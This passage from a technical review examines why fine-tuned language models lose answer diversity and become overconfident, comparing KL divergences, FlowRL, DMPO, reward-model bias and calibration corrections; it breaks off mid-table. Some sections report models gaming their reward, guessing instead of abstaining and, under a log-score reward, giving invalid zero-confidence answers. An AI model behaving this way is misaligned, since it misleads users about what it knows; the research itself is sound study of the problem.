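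These comparisons change the training data as well as the divergence. The model with the reverse-KL penalty kept training for reward on the easy questions and used no stored answers. In another experiment, which used the JS divergence throughout, Li, Zhou and colleagues rehearsed stored answers to all the questions instead of only the easy ones. Pass@16 rose from 72.4% to 76.6% on Bird and from 84.1% to 90.3% on Spider, while the accuracy of single answers on Bird fell from 62.8% to 57.4%. On both tests, the gain in pass@16 is larger than the difference between the reverse-KL and forward-KL rows of the table.

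The best evidence for the direction of the divergence comes from a series of runs with α-divergences, which move from reverse KL towards forward KL as α goes from 0 to 1. These runs shared the same division of questions and the same weight of 0.01. The last column is calculated from the loss formulas. It gives the strength with which each loss raises the log-probability of a stored answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability:

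| Divergence | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Pull on the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 69.1% | 80.1% | 0.29 |
| α = 0.5 | 69.8% | 82.5% | 0.43 |
| α = 0.8 | 70.4% | 83.6% | 0.66 |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 1 |

Pass@16 rises steadily as the divergence moves towards forward KL, as the hypothesis predicts. But at a fixed weight, a larger α also strengthens rehearsal. With the JS divergence, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.2 had a similar effect, lifting pass@16 from 68.1% to 72.4% on Bird and from 80.8% to 84.1% on Spider. The α series doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because a weak pull on rare answers is part of what makes a divergence mode-seeking. To separate the effect of the divergence's direction from that of rehearsal strength, the experimenters would have to tune the weight for each divergence.

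In a smaller experiment that looked at variety directly, Li, Zhou and colleagues built a model that solved database questions in five styles, trained it further, and drew 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers used a single style, while the forward-KL version kept several. If the styles are about equally accurate, the reverse-KL penalty's target contains all five in nearly their original proportions, so the collapse was a failure to reach that target, as it was for the models that had to pick 1 or 2. The forward-KL model was also trained on stored answers from the original five-style model.

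### FlowRL fits the usual target with reverse KL

FlowRL borrows from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with reward maximisation, and present FlowRL as a way of covering all the good solutions. In the notation used so far, its loss for a sampled answer is

[log Z + log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]²

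where a small network learns to predict log Z for each prompt. The loss is zero for every answer only when the policy equals p\*, the usual target of KL-penalised training. Zhu and colleagues also state that they minimise a reverse KL, because they can draw samples only from the policy. If FlowRL makes answers more varied, a change in the direction of KL can't be the reason.

The gradient confirms this. For answers sampled from the current policy, the average gradient is

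2 Σ π(y) [log Z + log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β] ∇log π(y)

The average of ∇log π(y) under the policy is zero, so log Z drops out. The remaining term is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy to p\*. The learned value of log Z can make training more or less noisy, but it doesn't change the average update direction.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this experimentally in *GFlowRL*. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, average accuracy on mathematics went from 35.6% to 36.2%. Their method instead replaces the network with an average over the group of sampled answers, which keeps the same target and makes the gradients far more stable.

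FlowRL's actual target is also narrower than its formula suggests. To keep training stable on long answers, Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference model by the number of tokens. If every answer has L tokens, the loss is then zero when

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = L × [r(y)/β − log Z]

This is the usual target with β divided by L. FlowRL multiplies its standardised rewards by 15, which corresponds to β = 1/15. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the effective β is 1/15,000, so a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies an answer's odds by e^15,000. When answers have similar lengths, dividing by length creates no bias between long and short answers, but β is still divided by L. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' description of the division as a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when lengths are similar.

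Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, show how much the model gains from extra samples:

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 | Gain from 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 49.5% | 18.8 points |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 19.6 points |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 19.4 points |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 18.8 points |
| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% | 19.4 points |

FlowRL solves more problems than GRPO with either one sample or sixteen, but its lead is larger with one. By this measure, it improves answers without making them more usefully varied.

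A language model that judged solutions to AIME problems gave different results. On a scale from 1 to 5, it rated the diversity of GRPO's solutions at 1.21, PPO's at 1.15, FlowRL's at 2.64 and GFlowRL's at 3.93. Liu and colleagues don't report a score for the untrained model, so these ratings don't show how much diversity each method lost. A policy can also produce diverse samples without matching its target. In a synthetic test with a three-peaked target, FlowRL's samples after 500 steps were spread almost evenly and missed the peaks.

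Even the gains in accuracy depend on the setting. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues report an average accuracy on mathematics of 35.6% for FlowRL and 32.5% for GRPO. In the DMPO paper, Li, Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used different training data, and measured 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO. The sharpness of the target seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues varied the factor on the reward in GFlowRL from 1 to 10, accuracy stayed between 37.2% and 38.2%, whereas removing a clip on extreme updates lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

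### Matching within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes DMPO (Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization) as an approximation to a forward-KL fit. The policy generates eight answers to a prompt. The algorithm gives each answer a target share of the group, proportional to exp(reward/β) with β = 1/15, and a policy share, which is a softmax over the answers' average log-probabilities per token. The loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares. Li, Li and colleagues add it to the GRPO loss with a weight of 2 and use no KL penalty. Like MARA's target for good outputs, the target shares do not depend on how likely an answer was under the reference model.

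DMPO only loosely resembles forward KL. Forward KL penalizes a policy for losing a peak, but DMPO averages over the policy's own answers, so a lost solution never enters the group. If the policy has collapsed completely and all eight answers are identical, they have equal rewards and equal probabilities. Both sets of shares are then one eighth each, so the matching loss is zero.

Squared error also lacks forward KL's strong pull on neglected outcomes. Li, Li and colleagues chose it because they feared exploding gradients when the policy gives an answer very little probability. In the earlier example of an outcome with a probability of 0.5 under the target and 0.001 under the policy, the gradient under squared error is only 0.001, against 0.499 under forward KL and 0.007 under reverse KL. (The forward-KL gradient can't explode here, since with respect to the scores it is simply the difference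 between the two probabilities.)

Averaging over tokens can also make the target unreachable in practice. If two 400-token answers have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, their target shares are 20 to 1, which requires a difference of 3 nats per token, or 1,200 nats over the whole answer. The policy can't realistically reach that while still sampling both answers, so the matching term keeps pushing it towards the better one, much as the reward does. The term favours an even spread only between equally good answers.

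Li, Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten kinds of optimisation puzzle shown as images, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They measured how often the model gave a valid solution, and how good its solutions were relative to those of a conventional solver, with an invalid solution counting as zero:

| Training | Valid solutions | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| Matching term alone | 57.1% | 38.5% |
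| GRPO with matching term | 61.9% | 43.1% |

The matching term alone did about as well as GRPO, and results improved only when the two were combined. If avoiding reverse KL were enough to find better solutions, the matching term alone should have clearly outperformed GRPO.

With sixteen attempts per puzzle, solution quality reached 58.3% under DMPO and 51.9% under GRPO. Li, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that DMPO keeps a wider range of good solutions. But some of the lead must come from better individual answers, because DMPO was already 4.7 points ahead in the main test.

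DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's throughout training. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's higher entropy reflected confusion over individual tokens rather than a choice between strategies. Raising entropy would therefore not necessarily have produced more good solutions to these puzzles. GRPO's answers also shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed near 400.

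## What else could cause overconfidence and lost diversity?

None of the methods in the previous section isolated reverse KL as the cause of lost diversity. Reverse KL also poorly explains why a model writes "I am 99% sure", because a narrower spread of answers need not change the confidence expressed in the model's text. Other proposed causes include the examples the model imitates, the raters' preferences, the reward model, the way tests are scored and the chat format.

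### Reward models favour confident wording

A reward model scores whole replies, including any statement of confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how much such a statement matters. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3. They then asked which version a reward model scored higher. The results for one reward model, ArmoRM, were:

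| Comparison | High confidence preferred | Low confidence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the better answer | 2,884 | 89 |
| Two copies of the worse answer | 2,598 | 374 |
| Worse answer with high confidence, better answer with low | 1,754 | 1,198 |

Without the added line, ArmoRM chose the better answer 92% of the time. When the better answer had the low rating, that fell to 41%.

Even a small preference such as this can have a large effect on the target. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01. At that setting, if a confident ending earns 0.05 more reward, the target multiplies the odds of that ending by e^5, or about 150. Better inference wouldn't help, because the fault is in the target. The mechanism also acts directly on verbalised confidence.

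All fifteen reward models in the study preferred high confidence when the prompt asked for a confidence rating. Without that request, the preference was usually weaker. ArmoRM preferred the confident copy of the worse answer by only 1,510 to 1,358, and stablelm-2-12b-chat preferred low confidence for both better and worse answers. The worse answer in a pair is also not necessarily wrong, so a high confidence rating for it may sometimes be justified.

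The training results are weaker evidence than these comparisons. The paper states that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT. But across six test sets and two prompt styles, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.387 after SFT to 0.355 after PPO for Llama, and stayed at 0.369 for a Mistral model. Llama had little room to become more confident. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 98% before PPO, if it was overconfident throughout. A biased reward in this PPO run can't explain overconfidence that existed before the run.

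In that run, the prompts didn't include a request for confidence ratings, so the reward model rarely had any to score. Leng and colleagues also trained with this request added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Average ECE was then 0.403 for Llama and 0.373 for Mistral. The Llama result fits their diagnosis, since calibration got worse when the biased reward model had ratings to score. The difference for Mistral is too small to show much.

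### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters reward such text, the reward becomes

r(y) = true quality + α log π₀(y)

where the reference model's log-probability stands for familiarity and α is the strength of the raters' preference. Putting this reward into the formula for the target gives a distribution proportional to

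π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(true quality/β)

With an unbiased reward, equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Here the target distribution gives an even larger share to those that were already more common. On questions of fact, this sharpening can make a calibrated model overconfident.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair respond to the same prompt and have the same correctness rating. The estimate is 0.57 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in familiarity goes from one standard deviation below average to one above.

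These estimates don't fit directly into the formula. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the estimates come from averages per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 for the whole answer. Suppose the reference model splits two equally good answers 60 to 40. The target's share for the more familiar one is then:

| β | If α = 0.57 | If α = 0.0057 |
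|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 61% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 65% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 94% |

With the corrected value, β must be a hundred times smaller to narrow the target by the same amount. Typicality bias could still matter at the low β values that some developers use, but it is much weaker than the uncorrected formula suggests.

Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, and raters may prefer the more familiar phrasing because it is clearer. The same doubt applies to a second test, in which five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. Agreement was higher on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged the answers, than on a set of summaries judged by people. Human psychology therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless GPT-4 had learned the same taste from people.

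The proposed remedy is to ask for, say, five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. Even a model that always gives its single most likely reply can then offer variety, because that reply is a list. Diversity here is 100% minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings:

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
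| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from also asking for probabilities when requesting all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid ones when asked for a plain list and 87% when it also gave probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

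These gains show that a fine-tuned model can still produce varied answers, but not why it stopped doing so. Asking for a list would help whether the cause was the raters, the optimiser or anything else that made one reply dominate. *Verbalized Sampling* reports gains after SFT alone, before any training on preferences. Typicality bias also can't explain lost diversity in RLVR when an automatic check supplies the whole reward.

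### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

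Benchmarks influence training only indirectly, through the models that developers choose to build and release, but RLVR often uses the same scoring directly as its reward. Suppose a model abstains on half of a set of questions it can't tell apart, and its guesses on the rest are right 10% of the time. The reverse-KL fit multiplies the odds of guessing by exp(0.1/β). Abstentions fall from 50% to 27% at β = 0.1 and to about 0.005% at β = 0.01.

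A model can guess without being overconfident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Comparing the replies would have shown that the model was unsure, even though each one looked certain. The account by Kalai and colleagues therefore better explains why models rarely write "I don't know" than why many samples agree on the same wrong answer.

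A calibrated model can also make many mistakes. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 measurements for the further loss of calibration after reinforcement learning, but don't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

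One such comparison would use the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and tells the model the threshold t. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering. If scoring causes the guessing, training under this rule should bring abstentions back.

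### Answers in the model's own turn

Chat software divides a conversation into turns by the user and turns by the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether a model trusts an answer more when it appears in the assistant's turn. Six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families rated each of the four options to MMLU questions, once in each position:

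| Measure | Extra confidence in assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect. A narrower distribution of answers can't explain the difference either, because the model judged the same answers in both positions.

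The experiment has some weaknesses. Three of every four options were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence overall tends to improve ECE. The wording of the two prompts also differed, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. The researchers didn't run the same comparison on the base models, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning creates the effect.

Moving the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's also leaves much of the overconfidence. Only one option can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from 135% to 243% when the answer was in the user's turn and from 198% to 315% when it was in the assistant's.

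A separate test in the same paper compared the effects of fine-tuning and the chat format, using the probabilities of the lettered options. Fine-tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points without the chat format, and adding the format raised it by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase in this test came from fine-tuning itself.

### Imitating authors who know more, or less

SFT can produce overconfident statements even if every training example is correct. Suppose experts answer questions that the model can't tell apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. The experts know which is right each time, so they always answer correctly and add "I am certain". The best-fitting model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and always adds that it is certain. Its answer-token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it claims certainty for sampled answers that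 are right only 52% of the time.

A model trained to imitate people who know more than it does in effect fills in the facts it lacks with random guesses, then writes as if it had known them all along. More examples of the same kind don't help, because this behaviour minimises the training loss. If the people know less than the model, it learns to hedge about things it knows. The mismatch can also affect actions. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will use a calculator too rarely if it copies their habits.

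The evidence for this account is indirect. Xie and colleagues obtained good calibration when SFT used the model's own correct answers and correct judgements of its answers, as the account predicts for examples matched to the model's knowledge. But they didn't compare this with training on experts' answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced invented answers and later increased them. This is consistent with the model learning to assert facts it doesn't know, but other explanations are possible.

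### What each cause predicts

The proposed causes can operate together, and several produce the same symptoms. They differ more in what should happen when a developer changes one part of training or testing. Each entry below gives the predicted change in the fault that the cause is meant to explain. Brackets give the result where researchers have tested the prediction, at least roughly:

| Proposed cause | Larger β | Forward-KL fit, same target | Reward neutral to confidence | Answer moved to user's turn | SFT only |
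|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Smaller (mixed) | Same | Same | Same | Absent (mixed) |
| Inference error from reverse KL | Smaller (mixed) | Smaller (partly supported) | Same | Same | Absent (mixed) |
| Reward favours confident wording | Smaller | Same | Smaller (supported) | No prediction | Absent (contradicted) |
| Raters prefer familiar text | Smaller | Same | Same | Same | Absent (mixed) |
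| Scoring rewards guessing | Smaller | Larger | Same | Same | Absent |
| Trust in the assistant's turn | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Smaller (supported) | No prediction |
| Authors' knowledge differs | Same | Same | Same | No prediction | Present (mixed) |

Raising β is a poor way to tell the causes apart, because five of the seven predict the same direction of change. Sinha and colleagues, who blame reward maximisation itself, also expect a stronger penalty to counteract the collapse. The results are also mixed, since a KL penalty preserved more solutions on database questions but fewer on mathematics.

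Changing the direction of the fit while keeping the same target is a better way to distinguish between causes. The comparison of PPO and DPG by Zhao and colleagues partly supports the reverse-KL account, but it didn't measure calibration, and later experiments on diversity changed the data or the target along with the direction. A forward-KL fit should make guessing worse. Each question's own target strongly favours the right answer over "I don't know", so a model that learns from those targets almost never abstains. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, abstentions would fall from 27% under the reverse-KL fit to about 0.05%.

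To test the effect of the reward, Leng and colleagues retrained their reward models to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, and average ECE fell to 0.315 for Llama and 0.299 for Mistral. This supports their diagnosis, but the new reward favours calibrated statements, so it could also correct overconfidence that came from somewhere else. A biased reward can't be the only cause, because their SFT models were badly overconfident before PPO.

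The clearest evidence on diversity comes from SFT alone. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent model replies to the same prompt coincide, divided by the same rate for human replies. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where similarity between programs replaced exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

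Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and the target's chances of coincidence is at most the square root of the forward KL. Their proof uses total variation distance, which is the same in both directions, so the bound also holds for reverse KL. A policy that is close enough to its target under either divergence must therefore have roughly the same diversity as its target.

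SFT can also reduce diversity. Karouzos and colleagues (2026), cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that some model families lose the most diversity during SFT and others during DPO. A loss during SFT can come from examples that are too narrow or too few, but not from a reward or a reverse-KL fit. The evidence described earlier on how SFT affects calibration is equally mixed.

### A wrong likelihood can fit any result

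Several of these rivals also fit inside the Bayesian account. If a reward contains a bias b(y), the weight of an output becomes

exp((r(y) + b(y))/β) = exp(r(y)/β) × exp(b(y)/β)

The second factor is an error in the likelihood, whereby a rater's liking for confident or familiar text counts as evidence that an answer is good. Exact inference from this likelihood gives an overconfident or repetitive model, just as Bayes' rule gives a wrong answer about the unsigned letter if someone misstates how often Anna uses blue ink. The imitation account describes a faulty prior, because the SFT model usually serves as the reference model.

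But if researchers can choose the bias after seeing the trained model, this description can fit any result. Suppose training raises the share of replies that end with "I am certain" from 50% to 95%. At β = 0.1, a bias of 0.1 × log 19, or about 0.29, accounts for the change exactly. If the share had fallen to 5% instead, a bias of about −0.29 would have accounted for the drop.

A researcher can make the account testable again by measuring the reward separately, scoring the same answers with and without the confident ending. If the ending adds 0.29 to the reward and nothing else differs, the target should contain it 95% of the time at β = 0.1 and 81% of the time at β = 0.2. A policy that reaches 95% at both settings has missed its target at β = 0.2. The comparisons by Leng and colleagues show which ending a reward model prefers, but this calculation needs the size of the reward gap, which a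 count of preferences doesn't give.

Typicality bias can be tested in a similar way, because ratings give an estimate of α before training. Among equally good answers of the same length, training should multiply the reference model's log-odds by 1 + α/β, with α on the scale of whole answers. If the multiple is larger, the measured bias explains only part of the narrowing.

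## Which corrections repair a model's confidence?

If raters' preference for familiar text multiplies a model's log-odds by 1 + α/β, dividing the log-odds by the same number restores their original values. This correction, called temperature scaling, requires no retraining. Other corrections change the training, usually by rewarding the model for stating its confidence accurately. Each correction targets a particular measure of confidence and may not improve the others.

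### One temperature for every question

A network gives each option i a score g_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a temperature τ:

p_i = exp(g_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The options keep their order, so the model's top answer and accuracy stay the same. A developer chooses the τ that minimises the average −log p(right answer) on questions with known answers.

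If α/β is 1.5, training multiplies all log-odds by 2.5. A calibrated 70% becomes 89%, and a calibrated 90% becomes 99.6%. Setting τ = 2.5 returns them to exactly 70% and 90%.

A single temperature can't undo a shift that depends on the reward. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answer 70% on every question, which makes the log-odds 0.85. Raters who can't check the facts score that answer 0.2 higher than the alternative on half the questions and 0.2 lower on the other half. At β = 0.1, the target's log-odds are 2.85 on the first half and −1.15 on the second, where the model now prefers the other answer:

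| Reward favours | Confidence in top answer | Share right | Confidence at the best single τ (6.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| The other answer | 76% | 30% | 54% |

The temperature reduces the calibration error from 35 percentage points to 17. An adaptive temperature, which varies with the input, could eliminate the error on the first half of the questions by using τ = 3.4. On the second half, even an infinite temperature leaves the confidence at 50%, which is 20 points too high. The adaptive method must also distinguish questions in the first half from those in the second.

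### The pretrained model as a reference

Questions with known answers are expensive to collect in fields such as medicine. Pretrained models are usually better calibrated than their fine-tuned versions, so several methods correct the fine-tuned model's confidence using the pretrained model's confidence instead of known answers.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* shows that choosing the temperature that brings a fine-tuned model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's makes the fine-tuned model underconfident, because the two models' top answers sometimes differ. Suppose there are two options, and the fine-tuned model gives A 95% while the pretrained model gives it 40%. No temperature brings A below 50%, so the closest fit has an infinite temperature. The paper claims the same for any number of options whenever the pretrained model gives the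 fine-tuned model's top answer less than an equal share of the probability. This isn't always true with more than two options, since both models may still give low probability to the same options.

In the Bayesian reading, the pretrained model roughly plays the part of the prior. If the reward contained real information about which answers are right, the prior's confidence is out of date wherever that information changed the answer. The paper's method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. These are its average ECEs over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

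| Fine-tuned model | No correction | Temperature from labels | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

DACA did about as well as the method that used labels, although that method had only a small validation set for each subject. The remaining error is hard to interpret because some subjects have only about 100 test questions. With so few answers in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points.

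The reference model doesn't have to be the one that was fine-tuned. With a pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. DACA also works on P(True). It lowered the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.310 to 0.052 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The temperature has to be refitted for each new task, but this requires only unlabelled questions. *SupportCal* (2026) also fits a single temperature, but uses pretrained models to weight each sample in the fit.

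*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) replaces the fine-tuned model's confidence with an estimate based on the base model. One version feeds the fine-tuned model's answer into the base model and uses the average token probability as the confidence. Another version, which needs less computation, learns to map the fine-tuned model's internal states to those of the base model. Across five datasets and three model families, BaseCal lowered ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that need no labels.

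Base-model confidence can also fail. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested it on five Qwen3 models and found that it performed worse than agreement among samples for every model and dataset. This may be because these models reason before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often poorly calibrated on answers that follow step-by-step reasoning.

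*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes moving the model's answer to the user's turn before asking for confidence. A developer without access to a pretrained model can still do this. It requires one extra query and leaves the answer unchanged.

### Further training on right answers

A short round of supervised training can correct a model's confidence differently from question to question. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a version called calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) to train three DPO models and one RLHF model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions labelled with the correct letter. CFT minimises −log π(correct letter), as temperature scaling does, but adjusts millions of parameters instead of one.

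A second version, regularised CFT, also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. The averages below cover all four models, and ECE refers to the probability of the chosen letter. The familiar questions come from the same three datasets as the training questions, and ARC-Challenge is a separate set of school science questions:

| Correction | ECE, familiar | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, ARC |
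|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.174 | 0.118 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| One temperature | 0.080 | 0.076 | 57.8% | 68.1% |
| CFT | 0.045 | 0.042 | 60.0% | 72.8% |
| Regularised CFT | 0.083 | 0.075 | 77.9% | 72.2% |

Temperature scaling with a single temperature removed more than half of the calibration error on familiar questions, so much of the damage was fairly uniform sharpening, which either a narrow target or a reverse-KL fit could cause. CFT removed more of the error and raised accuracy, but its lead over temperature scaling is less clear than the averages suggest. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CFT on ARC for two of the four models. It also did better on familiar questions for every model when ECE covers the probabilities of all four answer letters. Like the familiar questions, ARC uses lettered options, so CFT's gain there doesn't show that it repairs confidence in free text.

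Xiao and colleagues propose an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible, to explain why the regularised version is less well calibrated. In deriving their bounds, they assume that the model can represent any distribution. But such a model could keep all its answers and bring the ECE of the chosen letters to zero by setting its confidence in each to its overall accuracy. The trade-off in the experiments must therefore come from the training method.

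### Correcting the reward model

RLHF can reward confident wording directly, because reward models tend to prefer it. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections for this. The first, PPO-M, uses the retrained reward model from the previous section, which prefers high confidence only on better answers. The training data are answers with random confidence ratings attached, and the loss for each pair is

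−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and "high" or "low" is the rating.

The second correction, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model but removes the rating before scoring the answer. The policy then receives

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the score without the rating, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 with a stated confidence of 90% and 1.1 with 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 and 0.9.

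This formula's reward is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one. The formula therefore doesn't reward calibration, and good calibration under PPO-C depends on the KL penalty or on stopping training before the policy reaches those extremes.

The averages below cover six sets of questions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning:

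| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Llama accuracy | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.355 | 0.562 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 0.548 | 59.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.564 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 0.559 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.558 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 0.568 | 59.7% |

Accuracy didn't fall, and scores on two tests of chat quality changed little. The training used general prompts, so the lower ECE carried over to tasks it didn't target. But AUROC hardly changed. The models' confidence scores were mostly just lower, and they still distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

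A version for DPO, which adds the two comparisons from PPO-M to the DPO loss, did better. For a Mistral model, average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633, and accuracy rose by one point. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data achieved part of this improvement, with an ECE of 0.283 and an AUROC of 0.575.

### A proper scoring rule in the reward

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds it to the reward in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

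c − (q − c)²

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every proper rule has the second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a truthful model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so it beats a truthful answer whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. In a test that asked for the next draw from five options with unknown odds, a model trained with the logarithmic score learned to give an invalid answer almost every time, with zero confidence. Its accuracy and ECE were both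 zero. The Brier version was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version didn't fail in this way, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

The formula for the expected reward also shows that reverse KL doesn't by itself rule out calibration. In the earlier example with indistinguishable questions, the reverse-KL fit depended on the average reward, which favoured the more likely answer too strongly. RLCR keeps the same divergence but changes the reward, so that the average reward for a stated confidence is highest at the true probability, p. If the reference model stated every confidence equally often, the reverse-KL fit would be a bell curve around p with a standard deviation of √(β/2), or about 7 percentage points at β = 0.01.

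The RLCR experiments used no KL penalty. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained it on HotpotQA, and tested it there and on six unfamiliar datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
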